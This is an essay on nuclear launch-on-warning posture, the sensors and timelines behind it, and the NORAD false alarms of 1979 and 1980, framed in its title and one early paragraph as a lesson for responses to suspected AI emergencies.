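# Launch on warning, nuclear false alarms and the case against hair-trigger responses to suspected AI emergencies

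## Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves

Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands. The aim is to launch land-based missiles before an incoming strike can destroy them in their silos. The United States developed the capability in the 1960s and 1970s and put a version of it into its nuclear war plan in 1979. Soviet planners considered the same option. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so a leader would have only minutes to decide whether to launch, with no evidence of an attack beyond data from sensors and computers.

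Sensors and computers have sometimes reported attacks that were not happening. In November 1979, software simulating a Soviet strike got into the live displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. In June 1980, by the Pentagon's account, a failing computer chip put false missile counts into NORAD's routine messages. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American launches that had not taken place. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and reported it to their superiors as a possible attack. Nobody launched missiles in response to any of these alarms, and historians still argue about how close anyone came to doing so.

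A hair-trigger response is any drastic action tied so closely to an alarm that there is little or no time to check the alarm first. People who plan for a suspected AI emergency (signs, not yet confirmed, that an AI system is causing or about to cause severe harm beyond its operators' control) could create one, as nuclear planners have. The nuclear version has a far longer documented history, and most of its strange features result from missile flight times.

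### The weapons and the sensors

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launched from an underground silo can reach the other side of the world in about 30 minutes. A missile fired from a submarine close to the enemy's coast might need half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American Minuteman ICBM burns solid fuel, so it needs no fuelling before launch. When the first Minutemen went into service in October 1962, the Secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that a complex of twenty on normal alert could all be launched in thirty seconds.

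Nobody can call back a missile after launch, but bombers can be ordered home, and planners understood this difference early. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a scheme called Positive Control. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, explains that it let national authorities order nuclear-armed bombers into the air, where they would circle near the Arctic until they received an order to attack or go home. Under that scheme, a false alarm would do little more than waste fuel and fray nerves. Bombers also needed the head start most, because aircraft on a runway are among the easiest targets to destroy. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, found that in the early 1960s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the ICBMs, could get its whole alert bomber force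 airborne in as little as 11 minutes. Depending on the weapon, then, the same alarm could set off an irreversible response or a reversible one, meaning one that people can undo with modest losses if the alarm proves false.

Missile warning depends mainly on two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radars. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, so they can report a launch within minutes, while the engines are still burning. The United States put its first operational one into orbit in 1971 under the Defense Support Program. Radars bounce radio pulses off the missile or warhead itself, which they can do only once it has climbed into view. The first American missile-warning radars, in Greenland, Alaska and northern England, had a range of about 3,000 miles. They gave close to 15 minutes' notice, with a rough count of the warheads and an estimate of where and when they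 would land. Wainstein and colleagues expected satellites to extend the warning to perhaps 27 minutes. Today's radars include PAVE PAWS and COBRA DANE, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on nuclear command and control.

A third system, since retired, shows why one sensor is not enough. It bounced radio signals between the ionosphere and the ground across the Soviet Union and China to detect the disturbance that a rising missile makes. In 1966 and 1967 it detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, or 94 percent. Yet in 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, told Henry Kissinger that half of the initial reports from this type of radar were false. Both figures can be true because the first measures how many launches raise an alarm, and the second measures how many alarms are false. When real attacks are very rare, even an excellent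 sensor can produce alarms that are almost all false.

The standard remedy for false alarms is dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor, based on different physics, to detect an attack. In October 1960 the new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. A satellite looking for hot exhaust would have detected nothing. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, made the boldest version of this argument in a study of launch on warning later published by the National Security Archive (2019). They held that a false alarm from any one system was a negligible risk, and that the probability of correlated false alarms from two systems measuring different things was "infinitesimal".

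The chance that two kinds of sensor both give a false warning is the product of two small probabilities only if their failures are independent. Because the sensors rely on different physics, the moon or a cloud is unlikely to fool both at once. But both feed their reports into the same command's computers, so they are exposed to common-cause failure, in which one fault makes both checks fail together. The faults of 1979 and 1980 were in those computers, and people could recognize the alarms as false because they could check the sensor data directly.

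### The time budget

Decision time is the flight time minus the time that every other step takes. The rough calculation for an ICBM is as follows.

The missile leaves its silo 30 minutes before impact. A satellite detects the exhaust, and the report reaches the warning centre with perhaps 27 minutes left. Officers there have to judge whether the report is real. If they want radar confirmation, they must wait until about 15 minutes before impact. During these minutes, the military convenes an emergency conference in which the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders describe the attack to the president and go through the options. The president may pick one from a book of prepared plans, carried in the briefcase known as the football, and needs nobody's agreement. He then proves his identity with codes on a card, and the order goes out to the Pentagon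 and to Strategic Command, the headquarters that now runs US nuclear forces. Launch crews decode the order, authenticate it and carry it out.

Carl Builder and his colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Altitude matters because a missile that has just left its silo may still be in danger. Strategic Air Command planners had worried since 1968 about a "pindown" attack, in which submarine-launched missiles would explode above the silo fields to stop the Minutemen from getting away.

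The warning times from Wainstein and colleagues date from the same year as RAND's seven minutes, so comparing them is fair. The bottom row shows the difference.

| Minutes | ICBM, satellite report only | ICBM, waiting for radar as well | Submarine missile, coastal radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left before impact when the report arrives | about 27 | about 15 | 3 to 7 |
| From decision to Minuteman at high altitude | about 7 | about 7 | about 7 |
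| Left to assess, confer and decide | about 20 | about 8 | none |

The first column matches a remark from the time. Commander James Martin said at a meeting of government advisers in the early 1970s that there were "about 20 minutes in there" when the president might decide to launch on warning. The second column fits the figure people usually quote. Robert Gates, later CIA director and defence secretary, wrote in his memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints the passage. Gates's account is second-hand, but it agrees with the figure of less than ten minutes that the Congressional Research Service takes from outside analysts.

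In the table, requiring a second kind of sensor takes up about 12 of the 20 minutes. Some of that time can overlap with other steps, because the conference can start on the satellite report alone and the president can read his options while everyone waits for the radar. But the rule that protects best against a false alarm still takes more time than any other step, so anyone who needs to save time will look there first.

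The execution figure is less certain than it appears. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed 11 minutes for launch crews to receive, decode, authenticate and execute an order, plus another four for decoding and transmission elsewhere in the chain. Using their 15 minutes in the middle column leaves no time. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later the best-known critic of the posture, told the Archive that they were wrong and that launching took three minutes at most. He thought the 11 minutes might have been the standard in the late 1960s. Officials at the time were therefore debating the policy with estimates of execution time that differed several-fold.

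In 1975 Soviet submarine missiles were too inaccurate to threaten silos, but they could hit Washington. A Pentagon report from mid-1981 allowed 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface of the sea and attacks on the command system. It found no combination of equipment and procedure fast enough to assess the warning, make the decision and send the order in that time, even with US forces already on high alert, and rated the chance of an assured launch under attack "extremely low". A 1978 Pentagon study had said that fixing this would involve a way to pass launch authority very quickly to a surviving, properly briefed successor if nobody could reach the president.

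The president would also have little information. Wainstein and colleagues wrote that, with the radars of the 1960s, leaders in exercises had to decide knowing at best that a fairly large number of warheads was coming, roughly when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had fired them. Satellites were expected to provide much better information. But in 1970, after the satellites had been tested successfully, a Pentagon review panel still thought it might be impossible for any president to be sure an attack was in progress without confirmation that bombs had exploded.

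### Four ways to respond

Launch on warning falls between two older ideas. *Pre-emption* means striking first because intelligence suggests that the enemy is about to attack. Planners call this strategic warning, while tactical warning comes from sensors once missiles are in the air. The first unified US war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) of 1960, included pre-emptive options. After a 1963 briefing estimated that the Soviet response would kill 30 million Americans, Kennedy concluded that pre-emption was "not possible for us". *Riding out an attack* means absorbing the first strike and retaliating with whatever survives.

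The term *launch under attack* has been used inconsistently. It is the official American name for much the same thing as launch on warning, and the Joint Chiefs defined both as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. NTI, a non-governmental organisation concerned with nuclear risk, also uses it in that sense. Blair distinguished the two terms. Some senior commanders held advance instructions that let them act in certain circumstances, but they had to wait for confirmation that an attack was real, though not for evidence of massive destruction. He said SAC called this delayed reaction launch under attack. A State Department official writing in 1958 had a third situation in mind, in which bombs were already falling on British and American soil.

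The distinction matters because a computer fault or sensor error could trigger a launch based on sensors alone. Waiting for a detonation nearly eliminates that risk, because a detonation is hard to mistake. When the Joint Chiefs added "launch under attack" to their dictionary around 1979, they defined it as coming after tactical warning and "prior to first impact". An official could therefore defend a policy whose name suggests that bombs have landed, even though the missiles would be launched before any had.

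### The argument for keeping the option

The case for launch on warning starts from the vulnerability of missile silos. In the late 1960s American officials began to worry that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles. A few hundred of these missiles might then destroy most of the American Minuteman force in its silos. Hardening the silos would help only up to a point. But Soviet accuracy would no longer matter if the Minutemen could be launched before the warheads arrived.

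Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force who was by then president of Caltech and a delegate to the arms talks with Moscow, made the most careful version of the argument for launch on warning in 1970. He conceded that it was not a "sure tactic", and he did not necessarily want it as a doctrine. He wanted the capability to launch on "unambiguous" warning, because a Soviet planner who knew about it would find an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. As Carter's defence secretary, Brown supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the war plan, and planners included it from 1 October 1979, for Minuteman missiles only. His department described it as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence and no substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. In the 1980s the option expanded to include bombers and submarine missiles.

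Launch on warning can deter an attack as long as the enemy cannot rule it out. For this reason, Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to keep Moscow uncertain about whether the United States would do it. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, remarked in 1975 that it was no disadvantage if the United States looked irrational on the subject. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 made the ambiguity formal in 1981. Under the directive, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it must leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it might respond. The directive did call for launching bombers on warning, and described them as recallable.

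This is a clever position, but even an ambiguous threat needs real hardware and drills. I think that is the problem with it, rather than the usual complaint that it is a bluff. Missiles have to stand on alert, crews have to practise, and someone has to write the option into the book that the president opens during the conference. Blair recalled rehearsing launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, years before the option entered the war plan and while senior civilians were still assuring one another that it was not policy.

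The president may regard the option as a bluff, but the machinery around him will be ready to carry it out.

### The argument against

The oldest objection to launch on warning is that nobody can recall a missile after launch. In July 1960 the National Security Council's Planning Board compared bombers with missiles and called it "questionable" whether American doctrine would permit launching "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's information alone. The Board wanted a reliable network of bomb alarms instead, which would report actual hits.

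Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, held the same view more fiercely, at least as one witness recalled. When General Bernard Schriever argued for early-warning satellites because they would make launch on warning possible, McNamara was furious. He told Schriever that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs". The number was rhetorical (he settled on 1,000), but a larger force was a real alternative to launch on warning. A country with enough missiles, or well enough protected ones, can lose some and still retaliate, so it has no need to hurry. McNamara was not entirely consistent, though. In 1961 he had assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, convene the president's conference, and launch the alert bombers and a good part of the early ICBM force.

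Paul Nitze's opposition carries weight because he had spent his career warning about Soviet power and, in 1970, was seriously worried about the missile silos. He still thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a "time of intense crisis". Leaders would be most inclined to believe an alarm during a crisis. Nitze also thought the United States might "be forced" into the posture if its missiles came to look vulnerable, which is more or less what happened.

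The 1978 Pentagon study said that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but as a matter of policy shouldn't have to. This objection applies even if the attack is real, because he would be choosing among war plans, with consequences for hundreds of millions of people, in less time than it takes to read a briefing properly.

In the autumn of 1979, William Odom, an army officer on Carter's White House staff, criticized the new option in a memo to Brzezinski. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish whether anyone was attacking the missile fields. He also questioned the choice of targets, since many were Soviet silos that would be empty by then because their missiles were on the way to America. And if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave would destroy many of the warheads in the second, an effect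 that planners call fratricide. Odom wanted the option removed from the war plan, but his memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

The November false alarm came a few weeks later and only partly vindicated Odom. The satellites and radars showed nothing, which exposed the error, so in this instance the sensors were good enough to disprove an attack. Odom's complaint about targets holds up better, because even when the warning is correct, a launch that mostly hits empty silos does not limit the damage to anyone.

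The weakest premise in the case for launch on warning may be that the silos need saving. American submarines at sea and some of the bombers would survive a strike on the Minuteman fields. Builder and his colleagues at RAND favoured having the technical ability to launch quickly, for its deterrent value, but concluded that the survival of the ICBMs was not important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment". Defenders reply, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that the president can always wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, so a prompt option only adds flexibility. This is probably right in calm times, but it is much less reassuring for the crisis Nitze had in mind, when an all-out attack would no longer seem absurd and waiting would mean accepting the loss of the silos.

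### De-alerting, and the problem of going back

De-alerting means changing the weapons so that nobody can launch them within minutes, for instance by storing the warheads apart from the missiles. A president who cannot launch in haste must wait for better information. George W. Bush, as a candidate in 2000, called quick launch an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War and said that so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks". Barack Obama asked planners to reduce the role of launch under attack. Neither changed the alert posture, partly because Congress, in defence legislation from 1996 onward, barred the executive from de-alerting the missile force on its own, as Burr noted in 2001.

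The serious objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. If both sides have de-alerted and a confrontation begins, each has a reason to put its missiles back on alert, and each can see the other doing it. Whichever side finishes first will, for some hours, be ready to strike an opponent that is not ready, and the other side knows this. Precautions by either government could then look like preparations for attack. A milder form of the problem came up in 1971, when a committee under Kissinger discussed what leaders would do if they feared an attack on their missile silos. One possibility was to raise alert levels so they could launch on warning, and the Archive's editors observe that this could itself have alarmed the Kremlin and made war more likely.

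That example supports both sides of the argument, since it involved forces that were already on alert. Any posture that leaves room for a higher alert level has a re-alerting problem. How bad the problem gets depends mostly on whether each side has forces that would survive without re-alerting. If submarines at sea can retaliate whatever happens on land, a head start of some hours with the ICBMs gains little, and neither side has much reason to race. A country that keeps most of its warheads in silos is in a worse position.

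A missile that leaders believe is de-alerted may still be ready to launch. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles into service, and the Secretary of the Air Force assured Kennedy that "unusual safety conditions" meant they would take hours to launch. In fact, crews could have launched them immediately.

### The postures in 2026

US forces still stand ready, as they have since the Cold War, to launch promptly if they learn of an incoming attack and the president authorises a response, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the command network contains 250 separate systems, many of which the Pentagon is replacing. The last formal Nuclear Posture Review dates from 2022. The Trump administration is conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy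 review", and on 5 August 2026 two of the officials responsible confirmed that declaratory policy, meaning what the United States says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons, will not change, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

Russia's policy is harder to establish, as was the Soviet Union's. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagreed in a 2019 article subtitled "The Soviet Union Didn't". The Soviet military certainly developed other ways to ensure it could retaliate. It hardened some missiles so that they could launch after nearby explosions, and in the 1980s it built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system through which a few officers in a deep bunker could pass on launch orders if, for example,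 bombs were going off and the leadership had stopped communicating. A leader who trusts Perimeter has less reason to fire early. Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia's posture was to counter-strike on warning. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, permits launch on warning but does not require it, since it lists reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies among the conditions for possible nuclear use.

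China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept a small force that would have had to ride out an attack before retaliating. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military in the 2020s describe a shift towards launch on warning, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". The Pentagon is assessing a rival, so its account deserves some caution, but such a shift would not contradict the no-first-use promise. A country that launches on warning believes it is retaliating, even though it is striking first if the warning is false.

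The three postures also affect one another. US planners have long required damage limitation, the ability to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis, for fear of losing their forces. The US has the same worry about Minuteman. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading the review, reportedly wants to play the requirement down, which might ease that pressure a little. But Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on each Minuteman. The extra warheads would make every silo a more valuable target and give a future president more to lose by waiting.

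## The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, a White House aide. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The option to launch under attack had entered the American war plan two days earlier, and Odom would soon argue for removing it. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered what anyone could do with the four or five minutes left.

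The Pentagon's duty officer considered moving up to a conference code-named NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had been following a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom recalled that a few weeks earlier another radar had reported a track with "high confidence", and it too had been quite accurately following a falling space object. NORAD's confidence evidently applied to the accuracy of the track, not to whether the object was a missile. Odom could have put Carter on the line instantly, but Carter would have had only data on which "no confident decision could have been made".

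Over the next eight months NORAD's computers produced three larger alarms, on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980. Congress looked into them twice. Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), concentrated on the June alarms. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *NORAD's Missile Warning System* in 1981. Archives have since released many of the memos that Brown, Odom and others wrote at the time. The memos add much that the two reports left out, and contradict them in places.

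### Three levels of conference

Four command posts received missile warnings: NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; SAC headquarters in Nebraska; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, officers at the four posts held a conference to evaluate them. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference and counted how often officers had used each.

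| Conference | Who takes part | What it is for | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Judging whether the data indicate a threat | 78 on possible threats, 1,544 routine | 69 on possible threats, 2,159 routine |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Working out the nature of the threat and taking first steps to protect forces | 2 | 2 |
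| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Final action if the threat persists | None | None |

There were 147 possible threats in eighteen months, about two a week. Many had natural causes, because some things in the atmosphere and on the ground resemble a rocket's exhaust in infrared satellite data. Engineers could have made the satellites less sensitive, at the risk of missing a real launch. The routine conferences dealt with plainly harmless detections, or with sensor changes that might produce odd data.

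Equipment faults were a separate and much less well documented source of error. NORAD spokesmen estimated that a computer or communications fault sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of such faults before June 1980. The Senate's counts are therefore a good guide to how often the sensors detected something doubtful, but not to how often the computers failed.

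Threat assessment conferences were not unusually frequent in 1979 and 1980. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute conference on 21 June 1978, which ended when NORAD found a computer error in one of its radar systems. It was already the third that year, while the Senate found only four in the eighteen months from January 1979.

One of those four involved real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Navy fired several for training from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Early in a flight, a warning system can only estimate the range of places where a missile might land, called the threat fan, and one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the duty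 officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to hold it. He mentioned two missiles and a date of 14 March, while the Senate report gives four missiles and 15 March. The dates probably differ because of time zones, since 9.32 p.m. in Washington was already the next day in Greenwich.

The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four command posts. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the results. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could therefore compare two displays of any submarine-launched missile attack, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD. For ICBMs, they could check NORAD's figures against the satellites, but not directly against the radars.

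### 9 November 1979

On 9 November NORAD was testing the 427M, the computer system that processed its warnings, with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack. The simulated attack got into the live warning display. As designed, the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Brown described the alarm to Carter in a detailed memo, which went to the White House with a covering note, Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the warning was false, so they began alerting other commands and checking the data. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defence secretary was on board.

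Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds because they received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but neither the satellites nor the radars that should have tracked the missiles had detected any, though both were working normally. By Brown's account, the conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, so nobody called a missile attack conference.

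The simulated attack was a recorded scenario. According to the National Security Archive, test software that was supposed to be running had somehow crossed into NORAD's warning display. Newspapers reported, from Pentagon briefings, that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but by the Archive's account nobody had mistaken one tape for another. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not replicate the precise failure. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, then the commander, was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

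The wrong-tape version also makes the accident look like one person's mistake, which more care would have prevented. When Senator Hart visited NORAD after the alarm, he asked why anyone was testing software on the live warning computer. His briefers replied that NORAD had foreseen the problem and asked for a separate test computer, but had been turned down for "lack of funds".

Accounts of what happened during those minutes disagree. The headline of a later posting by the National Security Archive gives 1,400 ballistic missiles on the warning screens, while Brown's figure is "over 200". These are compatible, because Brown was counting only missiles from submarines. But according to the same headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", whereas Brown's memo has the matter settled in under six. The headline may be missing a "no", which would remove most of the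 contradiction, but that is a guess. NORAD's officers told Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. They had an interest in saying so, though Brown's timings support their account. The best-supported version is that NORAD had doubts after about a minute and that all the commands agreed within six to eight minutes that the alarm was false.

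The fighter take-offs do not show what NORAD believed, because sending up ten interceptors does little harm if the alarm proves false. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram for briefing NATO governments, instead attributed the take-offs to an earlier alert. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who wrote a book on nuclear accidents, found that there had been none.

The accounts disagree more about what the nuclear forces did. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews went to a heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Daryl Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that both forces were put on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown wanted to reassure Carter, but he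 was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, and Carter could easily have checked what he said. His version deserves more weight than the later ones unless the commands' own logs contradict it.

### Brezhnev's complaint

The Soviet leadership learned about the alarm from the American press, if not earlier. On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought an oral message from Leonid Brezhnev to the State Department, and Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, sent the text to the president the same day (Vance 1979). Some later accounts date the delivery to the 14th. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had read that nobody had told Carter or the defence secretary about it, and concluded that the world could come to "the brink of a precipice" without its leaders knowing. He said such errors must be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per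 cent".

Carter's advisers disagreed over whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign", timed to frighten Western Europeans shortly before NATO decided whether to deploy new American missiles there. He wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman (1979), the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, asked whether Americans would not be concerned if they learned of a similar false alert in the Soviet Union. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" with which officials handled them disturbed him.

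Both readings could be correct, since Moscow had good reason both to exploit the episode and to worry about it. Washington's reply on 4 December was close to what Odom had wanted, calling Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisting that American forces were under "reliable control". Two weeks later the Soviets answered that they had not been looking for a polemic and that their concern was "profound and natural".

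### 3 June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a message. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip in the equipment that assembled the message began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 missiles could become 002 or 200. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can turn one into the other.

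At 2.26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, where the staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller had standing instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, so he ordered the crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Then the display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their seats. Soon SAC's display showed Soviet ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

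Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes every command post had concluded, for three reasons, that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers on the displays followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and SAC and the Pentagon were receiving significantly different indications of what was supposedly the same attack.

Only the check against the sensors would have been much help in November, because the simulated attack was written to resemble a real one and appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. The June fault was easier to recognize because it produced nonsense. If a different fault in the same equipment had put the same plausible number into every message, officers would have had only the direct sensor data to rely on.

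The Pentagon's duty officer first called a missile display conference. He then moved up to a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way of ending the incident by ensuring that everyone knew there was no threat. But everyone involved was following procedure, which called for precautions once a threat assessment conference began. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

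On 5 June Carter read a fact sheet about the alarm, and Brzezinski (1980) forwarded it to Brown. The main airborne command post had taken off during the November alarm, but on 3 June it only taxied into position, where the Pentagon's watch officer held it. No fighters took off either. The fact sheet listed the cause as still undetermined. To guard against a repeat, the command posts had opened a secure telephone line, called Voice Tell, so that officers could override false computer data by talking to each other.

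Hart and Goldwater also noticed "an air of confusion" once the officers had established that the data were erroneous. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if erroneous data had come just before it. An officer who spends the critical minutes hunting for a computer fault could miss a real attack, which is a separate danger from the usual worry that someone will act on a false alarm.

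### 6 June 1980

Another false alarm began at 3.38 in the afternoon of 6 June, when the displays at SAC and the Pentagon both indicated ICBMs. As before, the sensors detected nothing and SAC crews started their engines. NORAD assessed the data as false within minutes, but false launches kept appearing while engineers looked for the source. By the end of the day NORAD was using its backup computer.

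GAO counted this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but the Senate report lists only the other four. The Senate's count is probably right. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written the same day, records that officers kept the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference and that the airborne command post did not move. Elsewhere, GAO wrongly attributed the March 1980 alarm to the Oregon radar that had caused the one in October.

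A smaller false alert on 28 May had preceded both. Brown mentioned three false alerts to Carter in a memo of 7 June, but the public knew of only two until the Archive published the memo in 2012.

### The date of Brzezinski's night call

Gates's story of Brzezinski's call could describe either the November 1979 alarm or the June 1980 one. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviets had launched 250 missiles, which would have left the president three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Odom then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

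In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November. Kimball dates it to 3 June, which fits much better. That alarm began at 2.26 in the morning, and the Archive's later posting quotes Odom on the Pentagon's conference call of 3 June: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". Brzezinski told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes, and SAC's crews did start their engines that night. The figure of 2,200 also suggests June, because it contains only 2s and zeros, the digits the failing chip produced. The 250 does not fit, but Gates was repeating someone else's recollection. Only the last detail in his account, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, points to November, so he may have combined two alarms.

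The date of Brzezinski's call affects how we should read Brezhnev's complaint. In November the *New York Times* reported that the warning had not been urgent enough for anyone to notify top officials. The Archive considered this misleading because Brzezinski had received his call. If the call came in June, the newspaper was probably right, and Brezhnev was right to say that nobody had told the president. Hart had raised the same issue with NORAD.

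### The chip that would not fail again

In mid-June the Pentagon blamed the alarms on a 46-cent integrated circuit, though its own task force was not completely certain. On 12 July Brown admitted to Carter in writing that the suspected chip had not failed again in NORAD's tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

Yet Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD did reproduce the error. They said engineers ran the system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping the fault would return, and on 6 June it did. The two statements can both be true, because an intermittent part might fail once more in a running system and then work perfectly when engineers test it later. But 6 June was hardly a controlled experiment, since it sent bomber crews to their aircraft and the White House treated it as another false warning.

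The chip remains the most likely cause. Ford Aerospace, which had supplied the communications equipment, concluded from its own analysis, with help from NORAD's engineers, that the chip was at fault. Ford and three other teams examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause, so nobody established why the chip had failed. The Air Force also audited more than 400 circuits, with over 3,000 wires, and corrected wiring errors. NORAD could not reproduce the suspected fault on demand for either November or June, which is the usual way to show that engineers have found the right one.

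### The repairs

The best repairs would work whatever had caused the fault, so doubt about the exact causes mattered less than it otherwise would have.

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that he had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. He had forbidden anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without first warning everybody concerned, a rule that depended on people remembering it. NORAD had wanted physical separation since before the alarm, but it came only later, when a $16 million test facility outside the mountain began limited work on 29 September 1980. GAO judged that this type of alarm should not recur, since nobody would now be testing software on the live system.

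The message format was the most obvious mistake behind the June alarms. NORAD had been testing its lines with what amounted to an attack warning for zero missiles, so one corrupted digit could turn a test into a warning of an attack. Engineers replaced this test message with one that gave only the state of the communications system and had no space for missile numbers. They also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a short code from the message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, the message changed on the way.

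This kind of check cannot catch an error that enters before the sending computer calculates the code, so NORAD added programs to trace each message through every stage of preparation and confirm that the output matched the input. GAO attributed the false alarms in part to errors in operating procedures and the lack of software checks on outgoing warnings.

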